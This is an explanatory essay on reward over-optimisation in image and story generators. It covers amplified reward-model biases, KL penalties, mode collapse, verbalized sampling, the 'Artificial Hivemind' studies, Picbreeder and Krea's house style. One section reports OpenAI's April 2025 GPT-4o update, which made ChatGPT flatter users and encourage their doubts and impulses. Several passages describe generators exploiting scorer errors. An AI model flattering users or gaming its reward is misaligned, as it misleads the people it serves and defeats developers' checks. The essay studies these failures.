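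Liu and colleagues noticed that their reward model tended to give higher scores to pictures with people in them. Training can greatly amplify even a small bias of this kind. Suppose 10% of the original generator's pictures contain a person the prompt didn't ask for, and the reward model adds 0.3 to the scores of such pictures. Against an otherwise equal picture, that raises the predicted chance of winning a single vote from 50% to only 57%. But if $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an unrequested person by $e^3$, or about 20, and 69% of the pictures will contain one. If $\beta$ is 0.05, 98% will.

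Any one of these pictures might be good, so a viewer who saw only one might not notice a problem. The same would be true of a story generator that had learned to write busy scenes full of dialogue, which the criteria of Spangher and colleagues might encourage. The loss of variety is a further problem that would remain even if every score were right.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

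One public case was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which made the model flatter people, agree with them too readily and encourage their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

According to that account, the update combined several changes that had each looked useful, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among its launch checks,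 and it released the update based on the other results, a decision it later called wrong.

This error differed from the one in Hong and colleagues' pictures. HPS gave high scores to pictures with obvious faults, so it was probably predicting people's judgements badly. The ChatGPT users may really have liked being told that their ideas were brilliant. If so, even a perfect prediction of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have led to the same result, because a reaction to one answer isn't the same as how much someone values the assistant after a month. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

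### The KL penalty and early stopping

The most common safeguard is the KL penalty. In the example, a $\beta$ of about 1.1 gives the best possible result with that faulty score. But finding that value requires knowing that C is bad, and a developer who knew that would correct the score instead. The penalty also treats all departures from the reference model alike, so it holds back good new outputs as much as bad ones.

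When Mao and colleagues added a KL penalty to training on PickScore, the rating rose to only 21.84, a gain about an eighth as large as without the penalty. When they trained for readable lettering, the penalty left about two thirds of the gain. They conclude that a large penalty prevents learning and a small one doesn't prevent over-optimisation. But the lower ratings are weak evidence against the penalty, because higher ratings may not mean better pictures. The penalty also did almost no harm in Zhang and Liu's test.

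Early stopping means ending training before the decline begins. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping, in that it didn't improve the gold score the generator reached at a given distance from the reference model. Liu and colleagues say only that the penalty, along with limits on the size of each update, delayed the unrequested people and the anime.

One stopping point may not suit every request either. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 50 pictures for each of 20 requests and found that the highest scores differed considerably between requests. Training may make the pictures for one request about as good as they can be while those for another still have room to improve. Any further rise in the first request's scores then probably comes from exploiting errors in the predicted score.

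Ba and colleagues blame the practice of aiming at one target score for all requests. But in their formula for the usual training loss, that target is an added constant, which doesn't change the direction of training. Their remedy makes sense without that argument, because it uses target scores that generated pictures have already achieved. For each request, they generate a set of pictures in advance, keep those that no other picture beats on the whole set of scores, and train towards the scores of the pictures they kept. They report that people preferred the results in nearly 80% of comparisons.

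### Using several rewards

A second reward may make up for a weakness in the first. Ba and colleagues trained a generator only on CLIP's score for how well the output matched the request. After 400 steps that score had risen by 7.3%, but HPS had fallen by 2.8% and another preference score by 4.4%. Including either preference score in the reward would have put some pressure on the generator to avoid the decline.

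Choosing how much weight to give each reward is difficult. Mao and colleagues tried training on PickScore and readable lettering together. Accuracy on the lettering reached 0.91, as high as with that reward alone, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly lower than before training, even though it was one of the rewards. In OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, a new reward similarly weakened the effect of an older one.

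Adding rewards also works only if their errors differ. Suppose scorer $k$ gives a work the score

$$r_k = v + c + e_k$$

where $v$ is its value to people, $c$ is an error common to all the scorers and $e_k$ is one that belongs to that scorer. Averaging ten scorers cancels much of the separate errors, but leaves $c$ as large as before. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, HPS and Grounding DINO make very different judgements, yet neither reliably penalises an extra limb, and training on both still produced damaged pictures. ArtifactReward helped because it measured something that the others mostly missed. That required someone to look at the pictures first and notice what was wrong with them.

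### Updating the reward during training

Another approach is to keep correcting the reward model as the generator changes. ByteDance did this for Seedance 1.0. Mao and colleagues did it without new human votes. They used a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, to make eight reference pictures for each request. Whenever the trained generator's pictures scored higher on average than the reference pictures, they took this as a sign of over-optimisation and retrained the reward model to score the reference pictures higher.

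The generator trained with the new method reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 from ordinary Flow-GRPO. But when 12 expert evaluators compared their pictures, the new method won 70% of the time on image quality. Generators with nearly the same score can therefore differ clearly in how good their pictures look. Even with the new method, training on PickScore somewhat reduced image quality compared with the original generator.

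Mao and colleagues got better results by replacing PickScore with DINO, a model that learned to represent pictures without human ratings. They trained a small addition to DINO to tell the reference pictures from the generator's. The resulting generator beat the original on beauty 72.4% of the time, and its image quality and fit to the request also improved.

Both versions depend heavily on the reference pictures. The reward model learns what distinguishes Qwen-Image's pictures from the generator's, which may include quirks of Qwen-Image that nobody particularly likes. Mao and colleagues used the same method to give a generator an anime style by changing the references. A developer who wants to please an audience still has to know which pictures that audience would choose as references.

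Collecting new human votes on the generator's latest outputs would address the problem more directly, but it costs more. Wang and colleagues also warn that a generator and its evaluator can adapt to each other during training, "often converging on shared blind spots rather than eliminating them". New votes help only if voters notice the fault, and people who vote quickly may miss it.

### Why a second reward model is a weak check

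All these methods require a way to tell when people's appreciation has stopped rising. A common one is to check the output with a second reward model that isn't used in training, as Liu and colleagues did with PickScore. If the second score falls while the first rises, something has probably gone wrong, though something may still be wrong if both rise.

In the example, suppose a second reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 1.5. It also overrates C, though less than the first. Its average score rises from 0.45 before training to 0.89 when $\beta$ is 1 and 1.47 when $\beta$ is 0.25, while the value to people falls to 0.05. With a model that scores them at 0, 1 and 0.2, the average would rise from 0.32 to 0.45 and then fall to 0.24, and the drop would be a useful warning. The developer can't tell which kind of model they have without knowing what C is worth to people.

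Reward models are likely to share errors because they are built in similar ways. PickScore and HPS both started from CLIP and learned from people's choices between generated pictures. If the pictures in both datasets rarely had extra limbs, or voters overlooked them, neither model had much chance to learn that extra limbs matter. The eight existing scorers that Hong and colleagues tested were right on 39% to 68% of the damaged pairs, so none of them would reliably catch this fault when used to supervise another. A second model with a different design and different training data should be a better check, but it needs testing on known faults to see whether it makes the same errors.

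People can check the generator directly, which takes fewer votes than training a reward model. With 400 blind comparisons between the current generator and an earlier version, the margin of error on the win rate is about five percentage points. A developer could repeat this check at several stages of training, though it wouldn't detect a very small decline. The judges should see many pictures from each version, because nobody can notice a drift towards anime from one pair. They also need more time to judge an assistant or a long story, since the users who tried OpenAI's update before its release liked it.

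## Why optimised output grows alike

A judge who compares two stories can't see that the same generator has written nearly the same story for hundreds of other people, so votes on pairs don't record the repetition. A reward model that scores one work at a time can't detect it either. Training can therefore make a generator's works more alike even as each one gets better. Researchers call a severe loss of variety "mode collapse", after the mode, the most common value in a distribution.

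### Three kinds of sameness

People who say that AI writing is all the same may mean that one generator repeats itself, that different generators resemble each other, or that a whole culture's output is getting narrower. None of these implies the others. If ten generators each wrote a different kind of story and nothing else, each would be repetitive, but readers would still get some variety. A generator with varied output could also narrow a culture if the people it replaced had produced more varied work.

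| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| One generator repeats itself | How alike its answers to one request are | Its answers before training, or different people's answers |
| Different generators resemble each other | How alike their answers to one request are | Different people's answers to that request |
| A culture's output narrows | How alike the works people publish are | What they would have published without generators |

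The claim about culture is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe the same culture without generative models. Researchers can give AI help to some writers and not others, but such an experiment leaves out what editors accept, what readers buy and how writers react when everyone's work starts to sound the same.

### How a taste for the familiar reduces variety

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the judges. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly (the mere-exposure effect) and to like things that are easy to take in. Judges may therefore have a typicality bias, preferring the more familiar of two equally good works.

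To measure familiarity, Zhang and colleagues use the probability that the reference model gives to a text, since a model trained on a vast amount of writing finds conventional text more probable. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=v(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

where $v$ is the work's value apart from its familiarity and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a term that is the same for every output to one request, which cancels.) The best generator under a KL penalty multiplies each output's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The familiarity term contributes a factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, so

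$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{v(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a generator knows three equally good jokes about coffee, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The exponent is then 5.

| Joke | Old probability | Fifth power | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock joke | 0.5 | 0.03125 | 0.92 |
| Less common joke | 0.3 | 0.00243 | 0.07 |
| Rare joke | 0.2 | 0.00032 | 0.01 |

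The chance that two people who ask for a joke get the same one rises from 38% to 85%. Without the bias, the exponent would be 1 and the three probabilities would stay the same. The rare joke can keep its old odds against the stock joke only if its value is 0.37 higher than the stock joke's, enough for unbiased judges to prefer it 59% of the time.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of human ratings of AI assistants' answers. They took 6,874 pairs of same-prompt answers that raters had judged equally correct, and checked whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with one language model's probabilities and 0.65 with another's, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other would be preferred about 59% of the time.

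Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A rambling answer may be less probable and less helpful, so part of $\alpha$ may reflect a reasonable taste for clear writing. The raters were also judging an assistant's answers, not fiction. The trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study disliked clichés.

The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a text of $n$ tokens, the exponent becomes $1+\alpha/(n\beta)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\beta$ at 0.1, a joke of 100 tokens gets an exponent of about 1.06, which reduces variety much less than an exponent of 5. I think the derivation correctly describes how the bias would make output more alike, but the measured bias may be too weak to explain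 most of the collapse.

### Variety lost before anyone votes

Some variety is lost before a generator learns from any comparisons. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, a family of language models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Their diversity score is 100% minus the average similarity.

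The original model scored 45.4%. Its score fell to 20.8% after developers trained it to imitate example answers, then to 10.8% after DPO on pairs of answers. So about 70% of the loss came from imitation. Bias in people's votes can't explain that part, although the writers of the examples may also have favoured conventional answers.

The training stage that most reduces variety also differs between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models that went through the same three stages. One lost most of its variety while learning from examples and the other during DPO. A third line, which went straight to reinforcement learning, typically kept 94% of the original variety.

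*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is enough to cause collapse, even with unbiased judges. Always telling one of three equally good jokes gets the same reward as telling all three, so maximising reward does not preserve the mixture. The joke the generator already tells most often also appears most often in training, so it gets reinforced most. A KL penalty counteracts this, but many developers use a weak one or none.

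### Asking for five answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that needs no further training. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with an estimate of its probability. They reason that a collapsed generator gives the most typical response to any request. When asked for a joke, it tells a stock one, but the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is itself varied. Asking only for responses with a probability below some limit, such as 10%, increases the variety further.

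In one example, the generator was asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye,". With an ordinary prompt, it wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method's diversity score was 1.6 to 2.1 times that of ordinary requests. For Tulu 3 after DPO, the method restored the score to about two thirds of the original model's. Much of the variety that training seemed to have removed was therefore still available. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

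| Task | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, just asking for five gave nearly all the benefit, but for stories the probabilities seemed to matter. In an independent comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking a model to list every answer it could. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, asking for all the answers covered 93% of the valid ones, while asking for probabilities as well covered 87%. Those questions have known lists of answers, so the result may not apply to stories.

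Zhang and colleagues report little or no loss of quality with larger models, but they used another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge quality. It is still unknown whether human readers like the more varied stories as much.

### Twenty-five models and the river of time

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that different models give similar answers in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real users, collected 50 answers to each request, and reported results for 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared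 it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

The similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for randomly paired answers is a weak comparison for a score of 0.8, because answers to different requests have almost nothing in common. Jiang and colleagues call their figure a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

For a fairer comparison, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question in similar language.

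To count ideas directly, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models. The weaver appeared in only 3.3% of those 2,150. "Two clusters" was therefore a poor description of the answers, which were arguably more uniform than that, since about nine in ten used the same metaphor. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so answers to other requests should vary more.

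This comparison still lacks answers written by people. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and perhaps most would do so again if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) compared stories that people wrote and revised in chains, each working on the previous version, with stories AI produced in the same way. Judges rated the human stories lower, but the human stories were much less alike. But when *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) sampled several continuations from the same point in a story, most models gave varied ones. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, with signs of convergence in 70% of cases at the third paragraph.

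### Reward models and equally good answers

Jiang and colleagues also tested how reward models score answers that differ but are equally good. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgements for each of 500 pairs. Reward models' scores matched people's average ratings less closely when the answers were similar in quality or people disagreed about them.

We should expect any imperfect scorer to show some of that drop. Suppose a reward model's score equals the average human rating plus an error, and the errors vary as much as the ratings do. The correlation between score and rating is then 0.71. Among answers whose ratings vary only half as much, it falls to 0.45, even though the errors are no larger.

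But errors in scoring equally good answers still matter, because training amplifies even small leads in score. Training can therefore make output more alike even if the reward model has no bias towards the familiar. If several developers train their reward models on similar votes, those models may also give the same answers higher scores, which would make the developers' generators resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes of such resemblance, but they haven't tested either.

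### Stories written with AI help

In an early study of human writers, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had some people write a very short story unaided and let others first get one idea, or up to five, from a language model. Six hundred readers gave 3,519 evaluations of the 293 stories. They found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most.

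The stories written with AI ideas were also more alike. On a scale where 100 means identical, average similarity was 90.0 for unaided writers, 90.8 for those with one idea and 90.7 for those with up to five. Unaided stories were only 10 points from identical, so AI ideas closed between 7% and 9% of that gap.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas from AI models playing a variety of characters. Among 97 stories, those written with AI ideas were slightly less alike than the others, by 0.5 points with one idea and 0.4 with five, though neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The estimates are rough because there were so few stories, but increases as large as the original ones would be surprising. The varied characters may explain the different result, but it is hard to be sure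 because no group received ordinary AI ideas and the participants were not the same people as in the original experiment.

In an experiment that bears more directly on training, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) had people write essays with help from either GPT-3 or InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Only the essays written with InstructGPT became more alike. This fits the view that the way developers train the helper, rather than the help itself, reduces variety. None of these experiments measures the effect on a whole culture, since the writers worked alone and nobody had to choose which stories to publish.

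### Can a program score novelty?

If a program could recognise novelty, developers could add novelty to the reward. Psychologists already score some creativity tests by semantic distance, which is how far apart words are in meaning, calculated from the numbers a language model uses to represent them. In the Divergent Association Task, which Jay Olson and colleagues published in 2021, a person names ten nouns that are as different as possible, and the score is the average distance between them. People who score well also tend to do well on other creativity tests.

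Honghua Chen and Nai Ding (2023) gave this test to GPT-4, and it scored higher than 96% of people. But they used a setting that always picks the most probable next word, so the model would give the same ten nouns every time. The test scores a single list, so it can't show whether a thousand users would get different lists.

Semantic distance also doesn't distinguish an original idea from an irrelevant one. In the Alternate Uses Task, people suggest unusual uses for an ordinary object. If the object is a brick, the irrelevant answer "Thursday" could easily be further from "brick" than the clever answer "grind it into pigment". Peter Organisciak and colleagues (2023) compared semantic distance with human ratings on about 27,000 answers to this task and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.26. A language model trained on people's ratings reached 0.81. This is good evidence that a program can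 score short answers like these, but only after learning from human ratings, as a reward model does.

Measures of variety have a similar weakness, since they can rise when the wording changes more than the ideas do. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, AI revisions slightly raised the measured diversity of the AI stories, but they seem mostly to have changed the wording and kept the plot. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, such as telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés. Measured diversity rose substantially, and the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 at best, too small a change to distinguish from chance. A generator rewarded for measured diversity could therefore learn to paraphrase or to write nonsense,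 much as one rewarded for rare wording would learn to write phrases that professional writers dislike.

### The work admired late

*Moby-Dick* sold poorly after it came out in 1851, and most readers had forgotten it by the time Herman Melville died forty years later. Critics revived it in the 1920s. Audiences can also change their minds quickly. Part of the audience jeered Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* at its Paris premiere in 1913, but a concert performance there the following year was a triumph.

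A reward model trained on readers' judgements from 1851 would give *Moby-Dick* a low score, which would accurately predict those judgements. If that score were 2 points below a conventional sea story's, training with $\beta$ at 0.5 would cut the odds of the generator writing such a book rather than the conventional one by a factor of about 55. If the generator rarely wrote such books before training, it would almost never write them afterwards.

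Collecting new votes wouldn't correct this, because people can vote only on what the generator produces. The mere-exposure effect also suggests that people may need to see or hear an unfamiliar work several times before they like it. To give unfamiliar works a chance they don't get in ordinary training, a developer could ask listeners to judge a song again after hearing it ten times, or reserve a small share of the output for works that the reward model scores low.

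Most works that people dislike deserve to be disliked. If one disliked novel in a thousand later became admired, a publisher who printed all thousand would have 999 failures, and the average early rating would not distinguish the one success from the rest. Disagreement among raters might be a better clue, and separate ratings like the 25 that Jiang and colleagues collected for each answer would preserve it.

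### Most commissions call for the familiar

Most people who commission a picture or a text don't want a groundbreaking work. A romance novel, for example, needs a cover that looks like those of other romances, or its readers will overlook it. Each customer also sees only their own order, so they may not mind that many others received something similar.

I think this is a good reply to anyone who wants every generator to aim for originality. It is a weaker defence of collapse, because a thousand covers can all look like romances without showing the same couple in the same pose. The typicality formula applies to equally good outputs, so it removes this harmless variety too. Sameness can also harm the customer directly, as when two bakeries on one street get the same slogan.

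Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI ideas but the stories collectively become less varied. A customer has little reason to pay for variety that mainly benefits other people, but may well pay to see five different covers instead of one if they or someone they employ can tell which is best.

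## How expert creators search for what is good

An expert creator is someone trained to make a particular kind of work. An expert in cover design can often do more than choose the best of five covers. They can also make covers, correct them and think of new kinds that nobody requested. Making, correcting and inventing covers each give a developer information that a rating doesn't.

An art director who chooses a cover from an image generator's drafts shows the developer which draft she would use, but she can choose only from what the generator has drawn. If she supplies a cover of her own, the developer gets an example that the generator might almost never produce, and training the generator to imitate it makes similar covers more likely.

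When an expert creator edits a draft, for example by moving only the title, the developer learns where the fault was and how to fix it. The creator can also explore. If she discovers that the stains on old library cards make good covers for ghost stories, she has found a request worth making, one the developer would never have found from votes on other people's requests.

By a rough count, an edit can record much more information than a choice or a score. A choice between two drafts carries at most one bit, and a whole-number score from 1 to 10 at most 3.3 bits. An editor who marks a run of words in a 200-word paragraph picks one of 20,100 possible runs, which carries up to 14.3 bits before she writes the replacement. Some of that information will reflect her habits rather than anything readers would notice, so a more informative edit isn't always more useful.

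### Breeding pictures

Interactive evolution lets a person explore just by choosing. A program draws a small population of pictures, each from its own set of numbers or formulas, which serve as its genes. The person picks the pictures they like. The program copies the genes of those pictures with small random changes, sometimes mixing two parents, and draws a new population for the person to choose from. The person can do this without stating, or even knowing, what they want.

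The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the idea of evolving pictures through human choice in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), with a program called Biomorphs. Nine numbers controlled the shape of a branching stick figure, and each offspring differed from its parent by one step in one number, so each parent had 18 possible offspring. By choosing the parent of each new generation, Dawkins got from simple trees to figures that looked like insects, which he hadn't expected. In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims used mathematical expressions as genes. Mutation could make the expressions longer, so the pictures could become more complex. In his installation *Genetic Images* (1993), visitors chose among 16 pictures on an arc of screens by standing on sensors in front of the ones they liked.

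The main limit is that people get tired. A program can calculate a million scores overnight, but Hideyuki Takagi's 2001 survey of the field found that most people stop after 10 or 20 generations. Music takes longer to judge than images because people have to listen to tunes one at a time. Listening to 15 eight-second clips takes two minutes, so 20 generations would take 40 minutes.

Picbreeder, a website that the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley and his students built at the University of Central Florida, got round this limit by letting users continue from each other's pictures. Woolley and Stanley (2011) explain in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* that each picture came from a small network that took a point's position and returned its brightness. The network combined simple functions such as waves and bell curves, and a pattern built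 on a bell curve has the same symmetry as the curve. The first networks had five connections, and mutations added more over time.

On Picbreeder, a user saw 15 pictures at a time, bred new ones from those they liked, and could publish the result for others to develop. Over seven years, more than 1,000 users produced almost 10,000 pictures, according to Stanley in *The Picbreeder Experiment*. They included recognisable butterflies, cars and faces. Stanley was breeding from a picture of an alien when it turned into a race car, according to an article from SPE, an engineering association. The alien's round eyes had moved down and begun to look like wheels.

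DarwinTunes, a project by Bob MacCallum and Armand Leroi at Imperial College London, bred short loops of music in a similar way. Volunteers rated loops on a five-point scale, and the software crossed the highest-rated ones. In the researchers' 2012 paper, 6,931 listeners had taken the loops through 2,513 generations. The music improved quickly for the first 500 or 600 generations and then levelled off. The researchers thought it levelled off mostly because, as the loops became more elaborate, crossing two good ones was more likely to destroy what had made them good.

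*From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a discussion of how musical cultures change, notes that the loops moved towards chords and rhythms that people enjoy in Western pop. It also cites the objection that real music develops through guided changes, not random mutation. A composer who dislikes the fourth bar can rewrite it, but a listener who rates the whole loop two out of five can't direct the change to that bar.

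Trained generators give this kind of search a better starting point. In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space*, Hall and Yaman (2024) had people evolve the lists of numbers that an image generator turns into pictures. Even the first generation of images looks something like art, instead of a few stripes. But users can reach only pictures that the generator can already draw.

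### Six pictures that a program could not find again

Woolley and Stanley took six pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder and used a program to try to breed them again. They used the same software but replaced the person with a score for how closely each picture matched the target, point by point. They ran the program 20 times for each target, with 150 pictures per generation instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations.

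| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts out of 20 | Median generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 965 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 2,320 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Picbreeder users reached the skull image after seeing about 1,100 pictures along its line of descent. Each failed attempt to breed it again went through 4.5 million pictures.

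This is because the skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish rather than skulls. Users had kept them because they were interesting in themselves. Selecting images by their resemblance to a skull would have eliminated them, and Woolley and Stanley point out that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have made this worse.

The successful attempts also produced more complex networks, with an average of 26 connections compared with 7 in the original crescent. The program had matched the target patch by patch, whereas people on Picbreeder tended to choose early images with features such as symmetry that later changes could build on. A designer would find the original crescent easier to vary.

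The experiment shows that resemblance to a finished work can be a very poor guide to the early steps. It doesn't show that wandering without a goal is a good way to reach a chosen picture. Wandering would almost certainly not lead back to the skull either, and Woolley and Stanley say that even a person who sets out to breed it again from scratch has virtually no chance. The skull is one of thousands of pictures that could have turned out well, and people remember it because it did. The rest of Picbreeder does show that people who follow their interest can reach good pictures of some kind.

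A reward model also differs from the program's score because it measures how appealing a picture is rather than how closely it resembles one target. It could therefore in principle replace a Picbreeder user, but only one user with one taste. Picbreeder had more than a thousand users, and a picture survived if any one of them wanted to continue it.

Another way to keep unpromising ancestors in the search is to reward results that differ from earlier ones, as *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) proposed. This worked well in mazes where heading straight for the exit leads into a dead end. But with stories, as described earlier, the easiest way to be different is to write nonsense.

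### Choosing the next picture to show

Random mutation wastes much of a person's patience on pictures they were never going to like. Preference-based Bayesian optimisation tries to avoid this by estimating the person's taste after every choice and using the estimate to decide what to show next.

Suppose someone is adjusting a photograph with 12 sliders for brightness, contrast, colour and so on. The program assumes that each combination of settings $x$ has some value $g(x)$ to this person, and that similar settings have similar values. Each choice makes it likely that the chosen picture has a higher value than the others, much as in the Bradley–Terry model. From these choices the program calculates an estimate of $g$ for every combination, and a measure of how uncertain each estimate is. A common rule is then to show the settings with the largest expected improvement over the best picture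 so far, $x^+$:

$$\text{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(g(x)-g(x^+),\,0\big)\big]$$

For example, suppose the program predicts that one picture will be as good as the current best, with a standard deviation of 1, and that another will be better by 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected improvements are 0.40 and 0.20, so the program shows the first picture, whose quality is less certain. If it turns out worse, the person keeps the current best. Other rules choose the comparison whose result should reduce the program's uncertainty the most.

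*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020) applies this to sliders by showing a grid of pictures. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) explains how the program builds the grid. The current favourite goes in the centre and the most promising new settings go at one corner. The program then searches at right angles to the line between these two, and the most promising settings it finds go at another corner. Evenly spaced combinations fill the rest. The picture the person picks becomes the centre of the next grid. If the grid has 25 pictures, each choice shows that the person preferred one picture to 24 others.

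A small preliminary study suggests that people with no experience of photo editing could use Sequential Gallery to improve photographs effectively. The 2025 paper adds a head start based on what earlier people preferred. Its participants were satisfied after about six rounds when they wanted the same look as the earlier group, such as a warm one, and after eight when their goals differed.

This method works well for helping one person find what they want with very few choices. It needs a modest number of sliders, and small changes must have small effects. Prose doesn't meet these conditions. The method also searches only among options that someone has already defined. A photographer who decides to crop the picture differently or go back at dusk has gone outside those options.

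### From Emu's 2,000 photographs to Krea

Developers can also ask experts to pick the examples a generator learns from. Meta's 2023 paper on its image generator Emu made this approach well known. Emu first learned from 1.1 billion pictures with captions. Meta then used automatic filters to cut a very large collection down to a few hundred thousand pictures. Annotators reduced these further, and people who knew the principles of photography chose the final 2,000 or so, based on qualities such as composition, lighting and colour.

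After brief training on those 2,000 pictures, Emu beat its earlier version on visual appeal in 82.9% of comparisons. The retrained image generators described earlier won roughly 60% of votes, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Emu started from a generator that nobody had yet tuned for looks. So few pictures can't have taught Emu much about the world. More likely, it could already produce attractive pictures and the training made it do so more often.

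Learning from examples can also reduce variety, as it did for the Tulu 3 language models. If the experts all follow the same principles of photography, the generator will probably learn those principles as a house style.

Krea, which makes image-generation tools, chose its house style deliberately. In 2025 it worked with the developer Black Forest Labs to release FLUX.1 Krea, an image generator designed to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, bright lighting and heavily blurred backgrounds. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), a blog post, quotes Krea's explanation of where the look comes from. According to Krea, developers had concentrated on whether pictures were correct, for example whether a wine glass was full to the brim. They had also trained on everyone's preferences at once, and had filtered their training data with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which Krea found to favour women,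 blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images.

Krea illustrates the last problem with one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. A separate generator could suit each of them, but one trained on their combined votes satisfies neither. Pooling votes can favour a compromise, as it did with the plain book cover, and training then exaggerates the compromise's lead. The table uses a plain average as the pooled score.

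| Picture | Value to fashion fan | Value to minimalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion photograph | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Minimalist drawing | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Smooth, bright portrait | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The portrait is nobody's favourite but has the highest average. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its lead of 0.5 multiplies its odds against either of the others by about 148, so the generator would produce almost nothing else. This happens only if there is a compromise that both people quite like. If they valued the portrait at 1, the generator would mostly produce the fashion photograph and the minimalist drawing, in equal numbers. Someone who asks for a minimalist drawing has also told the generator whose taste to follow, so averaging should do the most damage when the request leaves the style open.

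To fix this, Krea started from a version of the FLUX generator without the usual tuning, trained it on pictures the team had picked by hand, and then collected comparisons from annotators who shared a clear artistic direction and knew the model's weaknesses. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary on another blog, says that fewer than a million samples were enough, and that mixed tastes had led to simple symmetrical compositions and softened textures.

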